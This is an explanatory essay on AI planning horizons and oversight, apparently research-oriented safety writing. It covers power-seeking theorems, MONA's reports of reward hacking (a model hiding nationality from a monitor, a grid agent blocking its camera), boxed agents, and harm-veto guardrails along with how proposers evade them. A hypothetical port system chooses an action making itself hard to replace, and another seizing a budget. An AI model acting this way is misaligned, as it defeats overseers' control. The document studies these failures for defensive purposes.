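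Many systems have no end date and use a discount factor $\gamma$ instead, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of each later day. A container tomorrow counts as $\gamma$ of a container today, a container the day after counts as $\gamma^2$, and so on. The action is worth taking if

$$-c + b\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots) = -c + \frac{b\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0$$

which simplifies to

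$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

With the same numbers, the threshold is $1/1.1$, or 0.909. At that rate, a container cleared a week from now counts for about half as much as one cleared today.

Businesses discount far less than this. A rate of 5 per cent a year corresponds to a daily factor of about 0.9999, at which the loop would select an action that loses 1,000 containers today but gains one a week permanently. A delay before the gains begin raises the threshold, but if the first gain of 0.1 came after 180 days, the threshold would be about 0.988, which is still below a business's daily factor.

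### Far-sighted optimal agents

The port's managers know their target, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied how the discount factor affects optimal agents across many possible goals. They measure a state's power by how well an optimal agent could do from it, averaged over those goals. If every state has a random score between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move once and settle has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two random scores.

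When $\gamma$ is 0, an optimal agent considers only the score of the next state. If the scores are independent draws from the same distribution, it has no tendency to prefer states that lead to more options. A small example shows how the tendency grows with $\gamma$. An agent can stop, and receive one random score forever, or walk down a corridor, receive the corridor's score once, and then settle in the best of three rooms. With all scores drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that walking on is better is

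$$(1-\gamma)\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\times\tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$$

The corridor's score averages 1/2, and the best of the three rooms averages 3/4. The probability is therefore 1/2 for a completely short-sighted agent and rises to 3/4 as its discounting of the future approaches zero.

Turner and colleagues prove their strongest results for the limit in which $\gamma$ equals 1 and the agent maximizes its average score over the long run. Such agents tend to avoid settling in any one particular state, such as shutdown, if they could settle in at least two others. Turner and colleagues also show that an action which strictly increases power in the limit still does so when $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The further claim that such agents tend to take resources from others is, as Thorstad noted, only a conjecture. The theorems cover only optimal agents in finite, fully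 observable environments, and Thorstad's objections to counting goals apply here too.

### A shallow search can be far-sighted

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines the planning horizon as how far an agent looks into the future when it decides what to do. In a loop built on a predictor, this could mean how far away the target date is or how many steps the search covers, and the two can differ greatly. A program that compared every sequence of crane movements in the next hour would search very deeply for a target only an hour away. The port's loop compares five actions once, and its target is a year away.

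Reinforcement learning has a standard tool for combining a shallow search with a distant target. The function $Q(s,a)$ gives the total score an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and chooses as well as possible from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next situation. The second term includes the value of the best next action, which includes the value of the best action after that, and so on. An agent that knows $Q$ can therefore act like a perfect long-range planner by choosing the current action with the highest $Q$ value.

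For example, suppose a port can work normally and clear 10,000 containers a day on Monday and Tuesday. It can instead spend part of Monday refitting its cranes, clear 9,000 that day, and on Tuesday choose between an old method that clears 10,000 and a new one that clears 13,000. Without discounting, $Q$ for Monday is 20,000 for working normally and 22,000 for refitting. The port would choose the refit whether it made a one-step comparison of these values or searched through every two-day plan. It would choose normal work if it made a one-step comparison of Monday's containers alone.

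Limiting a system to one step of search therefore doesn't make it short-sighted. The predictor's forecast for the year after a5 serves the same purpose as $Q$ if it assumes that the loop will make the later choices. Even if it assumes that ordinary managers will make them, the loop still chooses actions based on the whole year's forecast.

### A short-dated target can be far-sighted too

Changing the target date to tomorrow doesn't help if tomorrow's target is an estimate of the distant future. Suppose the managers ask for the highest estimated value of the port company tomorrow, and well-informed investors value the company at $100 for each container they expect it to clear this year. Announcing a3 would make the company worth $390 million, and announcing a5 would make it worth $445 million. The loop would choose a5, even though the target date is only one day away.

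Investors might also deduct something for the risk of serious harm, which has a probability of 0.20 under a5 and 0.005 under a3. This deduction would reverse the choice only if they expected the harm to cost the company more than about $282 million. Harm to anyone else would affect the price only through costs to the company, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

In one case the short target and the long one are exactly equivalent. Let $Y$ be the year's container count, and let tomorrow's estimate be an accurate forecast by somebody who knows everything the predictor knows today, plus whatever happens overnight. Then

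$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid a, \text{tomorrow's information}\,]\;\middle|\;a\,\right] = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid a\,]$$

Today's best prediction of tomorrow's forecast for the year is today's forecast for the year, so maximizing either gives the same action. If tomorrow's estimator can be fooled, the shorter-term target is worse in one respect, because the loop can also raise it by making the port look better than it is.

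### MONA: short-sighted optimization with human foresight

Useful work often requires somebody to think ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer should do this. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a strategy its designers would not want, using at least two steps that achieve little on their own.

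Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to the actions that led to them, so the agent learns to set up its own future rewards. MONA trains the agent to choose

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make that judgement without observing what the action actually leads to. Like an agent that uses $Q$, a MONA agent compares single actions. The difference is that its long-range term comes from what the overseer understands, whereas $Q$ comes from what would actually happen.

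Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both exactly the same rewards.

| Environment | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Correct but very simple tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem | Lower measured scores, but better code by separate high-quality tests |
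| A language model removes an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decides using only its rewritten version | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| An agent on a small grid pushes a box into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the game after one box | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

The loan experiment used invented data in which the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training therefore rewarded the model for getting information about nationality past a monitor. In one example, the model described a Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it wrote that the same finances left "very little disposable income". The later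 decision depended on such differences in tone.

The break-even calculation applies closely to the grid game. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step, so blocking the camera to score twice raises its total if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives a limit of 50 steps for a whole game, so an agent that optimizes far enough ahead will block the camera whenever it has time to. Reward hacking became more likely when Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the optimization horizon. After they added noise to the overseer's judgement, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance and too short for hacking.

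Heath reports, from the original project's released data, that a neural network given ordinary training in this game hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of games and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, which scored each move by its predicted chance of leading to intended behaviour minus its predicted chance of leading to hacking. The best version produced no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this result to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work. An agent that seldom finishes the task has few opportunities to cheat at it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

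### Where the overseer's foresight comes from

MONA is a training method, but its formula could also rank the port's five actions. $r^I$ would be the number of containers cleared today, and the managers would estimate each action's later value themselves. Suppose they add 400 containers for reordering the berths (a2) because the new layout will last, and deduct 300 for the longer night shift (a3) because the crews will get tired. They deduct 5,000 for a5 because they want to be able to replace the system. Action a2 then scores 10,800, a3 scores 10,600 and a5 scores 4,900, so the loop returns a2.

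The managers might want to replace their own estimates with the predictor's accurate forecast for the rest of the year. The formula would then add today's containers to those forecast for the rest of the year, and the loop would return a5 again. Farquhar and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. They list prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval, but also warn that traders might notice a hidden nationality signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the action without knowing why it scored well. They add that if the overseer judges actions by running the agent's whole plan in a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

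They also tested a version of this in the loan task, scoring each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy responded to it. Although the optimization was still only one step long, the approval depended on outcomes, and the multi-step hacking returned.

This seriously restricts how people can combine MONA with an accurate predictor. The predictor can still help the managers understand an action, for example by forecasting whether they will be able to replace the system after a5. But if the managers use its forecast of the target as the approval score, they remove MONA's protection.

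MONA also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Similarly, if a5 made the system hard to replace and also cleared the most containers today, only the managers' deduction would count against it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for people to evaluate.

### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

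*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose rewards all arrive before it can affect the outside world. The agent, called Boxed Myopic AI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards in it are zero. The agent chooses actions to maximize only the reward from the current episode.

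The agent can plan many steps ahead within an episode. But a plan to gain power outside the room would not increase its reward, because the plan could take effect only after the operator left, when the episode's rewards would already be fixed. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence. The agent might still seek power over events in the room, because those can affect its reward.

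A physical room works only if the agent also learns the right model of where its reward comes from. Like the agent with the box and the camera, it might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer stores, and that it could trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change that number. Cohen and colleagues therefore give less weight to models that need more memory to simulate an episode. They assume that an accurate model in which outside events affect the episode's reward needs more memory than the true model, which can ignore the outside world until the door opens. Under that assumption, they prove that the agent eventually settles on harmless models with a probability that approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases.

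The guarantee applies only in the long run, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run because it considers an enormous range of possible worlds. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the agent would have a reason to give convincing answers even if they were wrong. They consider this less dangerous because operators could discover mistakes and adjust the system.

That depends on what people do with the answers. Suppose the operator takes the port's predictor into the room and rewards the agent for each proposed plan according to the plan's forecast for the year. The agent's own goal would not include what happened to the port, but it would get the highest reward by proposing a5. The theorem would still hold, and the managers could carry out the plan once the door opened. Sealing the room keeps the agent's own goal short-term, but the operator's scoring rule can still lead it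 to choose plans for their predicted long-term effects.

### Regulating by planning horizon

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a *Science* article that Bengio co-wrote, single out "long-term planning agents" for regulation. They are most concerned about reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. If people might one day withhold such an agent's reward, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to other long-term planners and warn that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in sufficiently capable ones. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such systems and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

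A regulator would need to decide what counts as long-term planning. A limit on search depth would miss the port's loop, which looks only one step ahead, and a limit on the target date would miss a loop that maximized the company's estimated value tomorrow. An inspector would have to check whether the score depends on events far in the future, either directly or through somebody's estimate of them.

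*Position* (2025) proposes using the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously as the criterion, instead of its planning horizon. These sequences would be easier to observe, and the criterion would identify an agent that worked unsupervised for weeks. But it could miss the port's loop, which can return a5 as a single action and stop.

### Whether useful work needs a long horizon

The main objection to short-sighted systems is that valuable work often takes months or years. An online post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that success at such work tends to come with goal-like behaviour. In its example, nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. By this standard, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from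 many starting points and despite many obstacles.

A one-year project also runs into obstacles that nobody could list in advance, so a system that can finish it has to keep finding new ways to reach the same result. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from whatever carries out the whole project. But people can provide the long horizon. The port's managers could decide to build a new terminal, divide the work into weekly tasks, and use a loop to find the best way to complete each one. After a storm or a strike they would revise the plan themselves, so the loop would never need a target more than a week away.

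People can also approve plans they could not have thought of. If a language model suggested letting ships book their arrival times, the managers could see why this would reduce queues and give the plan a high approval score. Farquhar and colleagues similarly observe that evaluating a plan is easier than producing and carrying one out, and expect that MONA could produce superhuman agents.

MONA would still miss some good plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move would not have approved it, so MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. When Farquhar and colleagues published the method in January 2025, they did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because reward hacking was still easy enough to detect and correct.

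The MONA paper also acknowledges an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that a model can learn to pursue goals of its own even if its training is short-sighted. MONA removes the reward for long-range schemes but doesn't guarantee that the model has none. This is less of a worry for the port's loop, which selects actions only by a visible argmax, but a language model that proposed the loop's candidate actions could have such goals.

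The managers' time may be the tightest limit. With a one-day target, they must decide every day what would be useful later, and a system that worked much faster than they did would be idle most of the time. Changing the target to one year would save them that effort, but it would also give the loop a reason to choose a5.

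## Using the predictor to veto actions instead of choosing them

The port's managers could keep the one-year target and use the predictor's other forecast, the probability of serious harm, to block dangerous actions. A veto of this kind has four steps:

1. A proposer suggests an action. It may be a person, a language model or an argmax loop.
2. The predictor estimates the probability that the action will lead to harm.
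3. The scaffold blocks the action if the estimate reaches a threshold.
4. After a block, the scaffold carries out a fallback or asks for another proposal.

*AI Safety* gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the deployment software compares these estimates with limits set in advance. If the patch fails this check, the software can request a revised plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

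If the port's loop returns the highest one-year forecast among the actions that survive the veto, the threshold determines the choice:

| Threshold | Actions blocked | Action returned | Forecast for the year (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | none | a5: make the system hard to replace or switch off | 4,450 |
| 0.05 | a5 | a4: take control of the customs budget | 4,300 |
| 0.01 | a4, a5 | a3: extend the night shift | 3,900 |

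With a threshold of 5 per cent, the veto allows an action that takes over the budget, because the predictor correctly forecasts only a 3 per cent chance that the action will end in serious harm. A harm veto blocks power-seeking actions only when they are likely enough to cause the particular harm that the predictor was asked about.

### Comparing an action with staying silent

A threshold of 0.0005 would block all five actions, including the usual schedule, which is also the obvious fallback. The Scientist AI design avoids this problem by measuring only the harm that an answer adds. Bengio and colleagues compare the log-odds of a harmful event $H$ if the scaffold releases an answer with the log-odds if it stays silent:

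$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{stay silent}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The scaffold withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. An increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of harm.

LawZero illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent. The scaffold then checks how likely harm would be if it released that number. That probability is 30 per cent, far above the risk of withholding it, so the scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

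In the port example, keeping the usual schedule can serve as the baseline in place of silence. Compared with that baseline, a3 multiplies the odds of serious harm by 5, a4 by 31 and a5 by 250. These are log-odds increases of 1.6, 3.4 and 5.5, so a threshold of 2 would allow a3 and block a4 and a5.

The rule is stricter when harm is rare than when it is already likely. During a storm, an action might raise the probability of harm from 0.10 to 0.20. That adds 10 percentage points of risk, compared with about 3 for a4 in normal weather, but it increases the log-odds by only 0.8, so the rule would allow it.

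### Judging harm by the most cautious plausible theory

The 0.03 for a4 could be an average over several theories of how the port works. Suppose three theories fit the records:

| What would happen to the customs budget | Probability of the theory | Probability of serious harm from a4 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff would correct bad spending | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Nobody would check the spending | 0.08 | 0.15 |
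| Safety inspections would lose their funding | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The weighted average is 0.03, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so a4 would be allowed even though it would be far too dangerous if either of the less likely theories were true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. A vote might override that person. Following the most worried member would always be safe, but would block far too much if some members held far-fetched theories. They therefore look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

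Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' simplest result assumes that the records are independent draws from one unchanging process. The veto uses the theory with the highest product of its probability and the probability of harm under it. For a4 the products are 0.009, 0.012 and 0.009, so the veto uses the second theory, that nobody would check the spending. This theory gives a harm probability of 0.15, which is above the 0.05 limit, so a4 is blocked. They prove that, after enough data, the harm probability under the theory chosen this way is at least as high as the true one. This is because the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, and a less probable theory can then have a higher product only if it gives harm a higher probability. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

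A port's records are not independent, because yesterday's decisions affect what happens today. For dependent data, the veto ranks the theories by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it has kept. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $K_\beta$ is the set of theories kept, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time,

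$$P(H \mid a, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in K_\beta} P(H \mid a, \tau) \qquad \text{if } \beta < \delta\,P_0(\tau^*)$$

Here $P_0(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's probability before any data arrived. The proof uses the fact that the chance of this probability ever falling below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. A small enough $\beta$ will therefore probably keep the true theory in the set.

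In the port, a $\beta$ of 0.1 keeps only the most probable theory, and a4 passes with a harm estimate of 0.01. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 keeps two theories and raises the estimate to 0.15. If the true theory started with a probability of 0.2 and the managers want 95 per cent confidence, $\beta$ must be below 0.01, which keeps all three theories and raises the estimate to 0.45.

Both results assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered and starts with a probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that nobody can check this without already knowing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what a safety guarantee was supposed to establish. The objection seems right for a system that deals with open-ended situations. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, belief can still settle on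 the theories closest to it when the data are independent. But a theory can match ordinary port records very closely and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

The cautious rule offers some protection against tampering. As long as the recording works, the theory that harm occurred and the theory that somebody recorded harm fit the records equally well. With a small enough $\beta$, the veto will probably keep both. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the veto can block the first attempt.

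### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible features, each on or off, and its average reward is the number of its "on" features that appear on a hidden list. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, so the levers with the highest average reward are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games.

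A veto with access to the hidden list almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1, explosions were common even with this veto. If every pull had a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, 93 per cent of full games would end in one. A veto that averaged over theories also prevented explosions at low thresholds.

The cautious rule rejected almost every lever when $\beta$ was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\beta$ was close to 1, it rejected few levers and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as the average. When $\beta$ was high, the rule usually underestimated the risk of levers that had an even chance of causing an explosion. The true theory was always among those considered, so the experiment did not test the realizability assumption.

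### How small risks add up

A veto checks one action at a time, but a port takes many. If 1,000 independent actions each have a 0.001 probability of causing serious harm, the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Each of those actions would pass a threshold of 0.01. To keep the total below 5 per cent, the managers would need a threshold of about 0.00005 per action. The total could be much lower if the risks were not independent. For example, if all 1,000 actions were dangerous only because of the same hidden fault in the cranes, the total might stay at 0.001.

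Comparing each action with silence can let risk build up in another way. Suppose making the system irreplaceable takes ten steps, and each step multiplies the odds of serious harm by 1.7. Each step then raises the log-odds by 0.53, so a rule that blocks increases above 0.6 allows all ten. Together, the steps multiply the odds by about 200 and raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.17. This happens because each step also raises the risk of staying silent afterwards, and the rule compares the next step with that higher risk. A fixed limit of 0.05 on the probability of harm would have blocked the eighth step.

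Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem, so their safety argument for the predictor assumes that the added risk of the whole deployment stays within a separate limit. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, but leave the details to later work.

### From selection to rejection

A veto usually does much less selecting than an argmax. Suppose the port's managers propose a1 to a5 with the same probabilities as in the quantilizer example, so that 1 per cent of proposals are a5. A threshold of 0.05 removes that 1 per cent and leaves the other actions in their original proportions. This amounts to 0.015 bits of selection, against 6.6 bits for a loop that always returns a5. (A veto that passed only one proposal in 1,000 would supply 10 bits, and the managers' own preferences would matter much less.)

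If an argmax loop makes the proposals, the whole system solves a constrained maximization problem:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A,\; h(a) < \theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(Y_T) \mid a\,\right]$$

Here $h(a)$ is the forecast probability of harm and $\theta$ is the threshold. The predictor's veto only removes options, and the aim of clearing more containers comes from the proposer. The combined system still chooses actions for their consequences, and nothing in it favors staying far below the threshold. Given a weaker version of a5 with a harm probability of 0.049 and a forecast of 4.35 million containers, the loop would choose it over a4.

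The proposer doesn't need access to the harm forecasts if it can try again. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate computers returns a short explanation after each block, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. At the port, a loop could propose a5, have it vetoed, then propose and carry out its next-best action, a4.

With accurate forecasts, such a loop finds the best action that the rule allows. When forecasts contain errors, the search also weakens the filter, because it tends to select actions whose harm the filter underestimates. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that a separately trained agent might learn from past rejections how to get around a guardrail. He called a fully adversarial contest "hopeless" for any imperfect guardrail.

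Bengio proposes two remedies. The predictor can also estimate how reliable its harm forecast is, so that the scaffold can reject proposals when reliability is low. And developers can train the agent and the guardrail together, as one neural network that answers different questions, so that training doesn't push the agent toward actions where the guardrail is uncertain. Joint training could help with an agent that LawZero builds itself, but not with the guardrail's first intended use, which is monitoring untrusted agents that other companies have already trained.

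Bengio proposes that an agent choose the action most likely to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. This differs from a veto because a high chance of success can outweigh a serious risk. Suppose a5 has a 0.99 chance of reaching the port's target and a 0.20 chance of causing harm, while a harmless plan has a 0.75 chance of reaching the target. If success and harm are independent, a5 achieves both goals with probability 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79, so the agent would choose it over the harmless plan unless a veto on harm ruled it out.

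Tests of vetoes on language-model agents have given mixed results. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had four models both propose actions and forecast their consequences. In digital workflows, a veto raised every model's safety score, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, the share of attempts confirmed to have succeeded safely rose from 20 to 33 per cent for one model but fell for the other three. With the veto, the models also processed about six times as much text in the workflows and three times as much in the household tasks.

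Forecast errors explain only part of this. Zhao and colleagues found that safety gains could persist after they corrupted the forecasts, so some of the benefit may come from making a model reconsider. They also found that agents broke safety rules after steps whose forecasts the researchers had verified.

### Who defines harm

The designers have to specify $H$, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question that they do not resolve. They say a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. In their view, $H$ doesn't have to be perfect for their argument, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That is less reassuring for the port, where only the guardrail stops the loop from choosing a5.

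A broader definition of harm could also stop a4. Bengio and colleagues' examples of harmful events include a system reducing people's ability to shut it down and resources becoming concentrated in a single actor. If the port's managers counted any transfer of budget control to the system as harm, the forecast for a4 might rise from 0.03 to 0.95, and either threshold would block it. An accurate predictor would also forecast this harm for a plan with innocent wording, such as the ten-year scheduling contract. But if the managers counted every transfer of control as harm, they would block ordinary automation too, because people no longer decide where ships berth once software assigns the berths.

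Bengio thinks designers can describe harm in ordinary language, without a mathematical formula. If a description has several plausible meanings, the predictor's uncertainty will tend to make the scaffold reject the request. He thinks society should choose the threshold, and that it may accept different levels of risk for different kinds of harm.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a limit on what any such definition can achieve. If a language model can produce any text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. For some rules about what a program would do when run, no such algorithm exists. A guard that enforces such a rule without letting anything forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted outputs. The result doesn't show how often a real guard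 would make mistakes.

Rules that name particular actions are easier to enforce. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce them exactly if it can see and stop every action. A port could therefore block every attempt to transfer the customs budget, but it couldn't expect to identify every plan that would gain control another way.

### Harm from blocking an action

Suppose a storm is coming and the proposer suggests stopping the cranes, which has a 0.02 probability of serious harm, compared with 0.10 for keeping the usual schedule. A veto with a fixed threshold of 0.01 would block the proposal, and if the fallback were the usual schedule, the port would end up with five times the risk.

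Comparing the two options avoids this mistake, because stopping the cranes reduces the log-odds of harm. But the rule needs a sensible default. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. For a system that acts, they require a conservative default action.

A veto also can't supply an action that nobody has proposed. If the proposer only tries to maximize containers, it may never suggest stopping the cranes, even when leaving them running will cause the harm. Blocking information can have a similar effect. Amer and colleagues warn that a cautious guard may withhold a warning or remedy that people need to recognize a danger, so a guardrail could create risk even if it stopped every unsafe output.

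### Shields and safety filters

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of veto a shield. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described shields built from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions at each step, or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In 2020 Nils Jansen and colleagues introduced a probabilistic version that compares each action's risk with the risk of the safest available action, so at least one action always passes. If the port allowed ten times the lowest risk, it would keep a1, a2 and a3.

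These shields need a model of the relevant risks in advance. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues present their harm bound as extending this idea to cases where nobody knows the true model, though the true model must still be among the theories considered.

Control engineers have a related method, the predictive safety filter, which Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed for learned controllers that nobody has proved safe. When a controller proposes an action $a$, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that solves

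$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \; \lVert u_0 - a \rVert \qquad \text{with every state within safe limits and the last in a known safe set}$$

If a safe sequence can begin with the proposed action, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that allows a safe sequence. For example, it might let a car accelerate toward a wall only while the car could still brake in time. If the filter can't find a new sequence at the next step, it continues with the one it already has.

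The port could apply this requirement by accepting an action only if the managers would still have a workable plan for returning to the usual schedule and replacing the system. Action a5 would fail this test even if its probability of serious harm were low, and a4 would pass only if the managers could take the budget back. The test would protect the managers' control directly, which a threshold on harm doesn't do. But it would be much harder to apply at the port than in a car, where engineers know the equations of motion and can treat standing still as a safe state.

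## Model predictive control: an engineering precedent

The predictive safety filter builds on model predictive control, which engineers have used since the 1970s to run refineries and other plants. Like the port's system, a model predictive controller combines a predictor with an optimizer. The predictor, usually called the process model, forecasts how the plant would respond to different sequences of control settings. The optimizer picks the sequence that scores best on a given objective while staying within set limits. The controller then applies only the first setting in that sequence, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. Because the end of the plan moves forward each time, engineers also call the method receding-horizon control.

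### Heating a room

A simple controller for a heated room solves this problem every hour:

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[(y_j - r)^2 + \lambda\,u_{j-1}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_j = f(y_{j-1}, u_{j-1}), \;\; u_{\min} \le u_{j-1} \le u_{\max}$$

Here $y_j$ is the forecast temperature $j$ hours from now, $r$ is the target, $u_{j-1}$ is the heater setting during the hour before, $\lambda$ is the price of heat, $f$ is the model and $N$ is the number of hours in the plan. Minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing its negative, so this is the argmax formula with sequences of settings as the candidates.

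Suppose the room is at 17 degrees and the target is 20. The room loses one degree an hour, the heater has settings from 0 to 3 that each add that many degrees an hour, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. There are 64 possible three-hour plans, including these:

| Settings | Forecast temperatures | Temperature cost | Heating cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 19, 20, 20 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 19, 20, 19 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
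| 2, 2, 2 | 18, 19, 20 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 17, 17, 17 | 27 | 1.5 | 28.5 |

The first plan is the best of the 64, so the controller sets the heater to 3. Suppose somebody leaves a window open for an hour, and the room reaches 18 degrees instead of 19. The rest of the old plan would bring it to 19 and leave it there. But the controller plans again from 18. The best plan is now 3, 1, 1, which gets the room to 20 an hour later.

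The controller can correct for the open window, even though its model contains nothing about windows, because it measures the temperature and recalculates how to reach the target. This makes it goal-directed by the functional definition. If engineers replaced the heater with a cooler and updated the model, the controller would change its settings, which a thermostat with fixed thresholds would not do.

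Commercial controllers have more complicated objective functions. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) found that the products it covered approximately minimized the sum of four penalties: for outputs that strayed from their desired path, outputs that broke soft limits, inputs that strayed from their preferred settings, and abrupt changes of input. No plan may break a hard limit, such as how far a valve can open.

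### Why short plans need a condition at the end

A controller that looks only a short way ahead can become unstable, even with a perfect model. Suppose a slow heating and cooling unit has been off. The room's temperature above the outside air equals this hour's setting plus twice last hour's, and negative settings cool the room. The target is 3 degrees above the outside air.

A controller that plans one hour ahead, and scores its plans only on temperature, starts with a setting of 3 and hits the target. In the next hour, the earlier heat adds 6 degrees, so the controller uses −3 to cancel the excess. The next two settings are 9 and −15. The temperature is on target every hour until the settings become too large for the unit to deliver.

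A terminal condition prevents this by restricting how a plan may end. A setting of 1 would hold the room at the target permanently. If every plan must end at that setting, the one-hour controller chooses 1 immediately. The room is 2 degrees too cold for the first hour and stays on target after that. Engineers can also add an estimate of later penalties to the end of the plan, or make the plan long enough for the controlled system to settle.

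Qin and Badgwell report that industrial controllers generally used horizons long enough to include the settled effects of every planned move. One product, DMC-plus, also had a penalty on the final setting that could work roughly like a terminal condition. If its plan still ended far from the desired steady state, the controller switched itself off.

### From refineries to data centres

Engineers at Shell Oil first used their version of the method in 1973, and Richalet and colleagues published the first description of industrial applications in 1976. The method suited refineries because their most profitable operating point often lies where several limits meet, and a steadier controller can keep the plant closer to a limit without crossing it. Richalet and colleagues reported a benefit of $150,000 a year for one distillation column.

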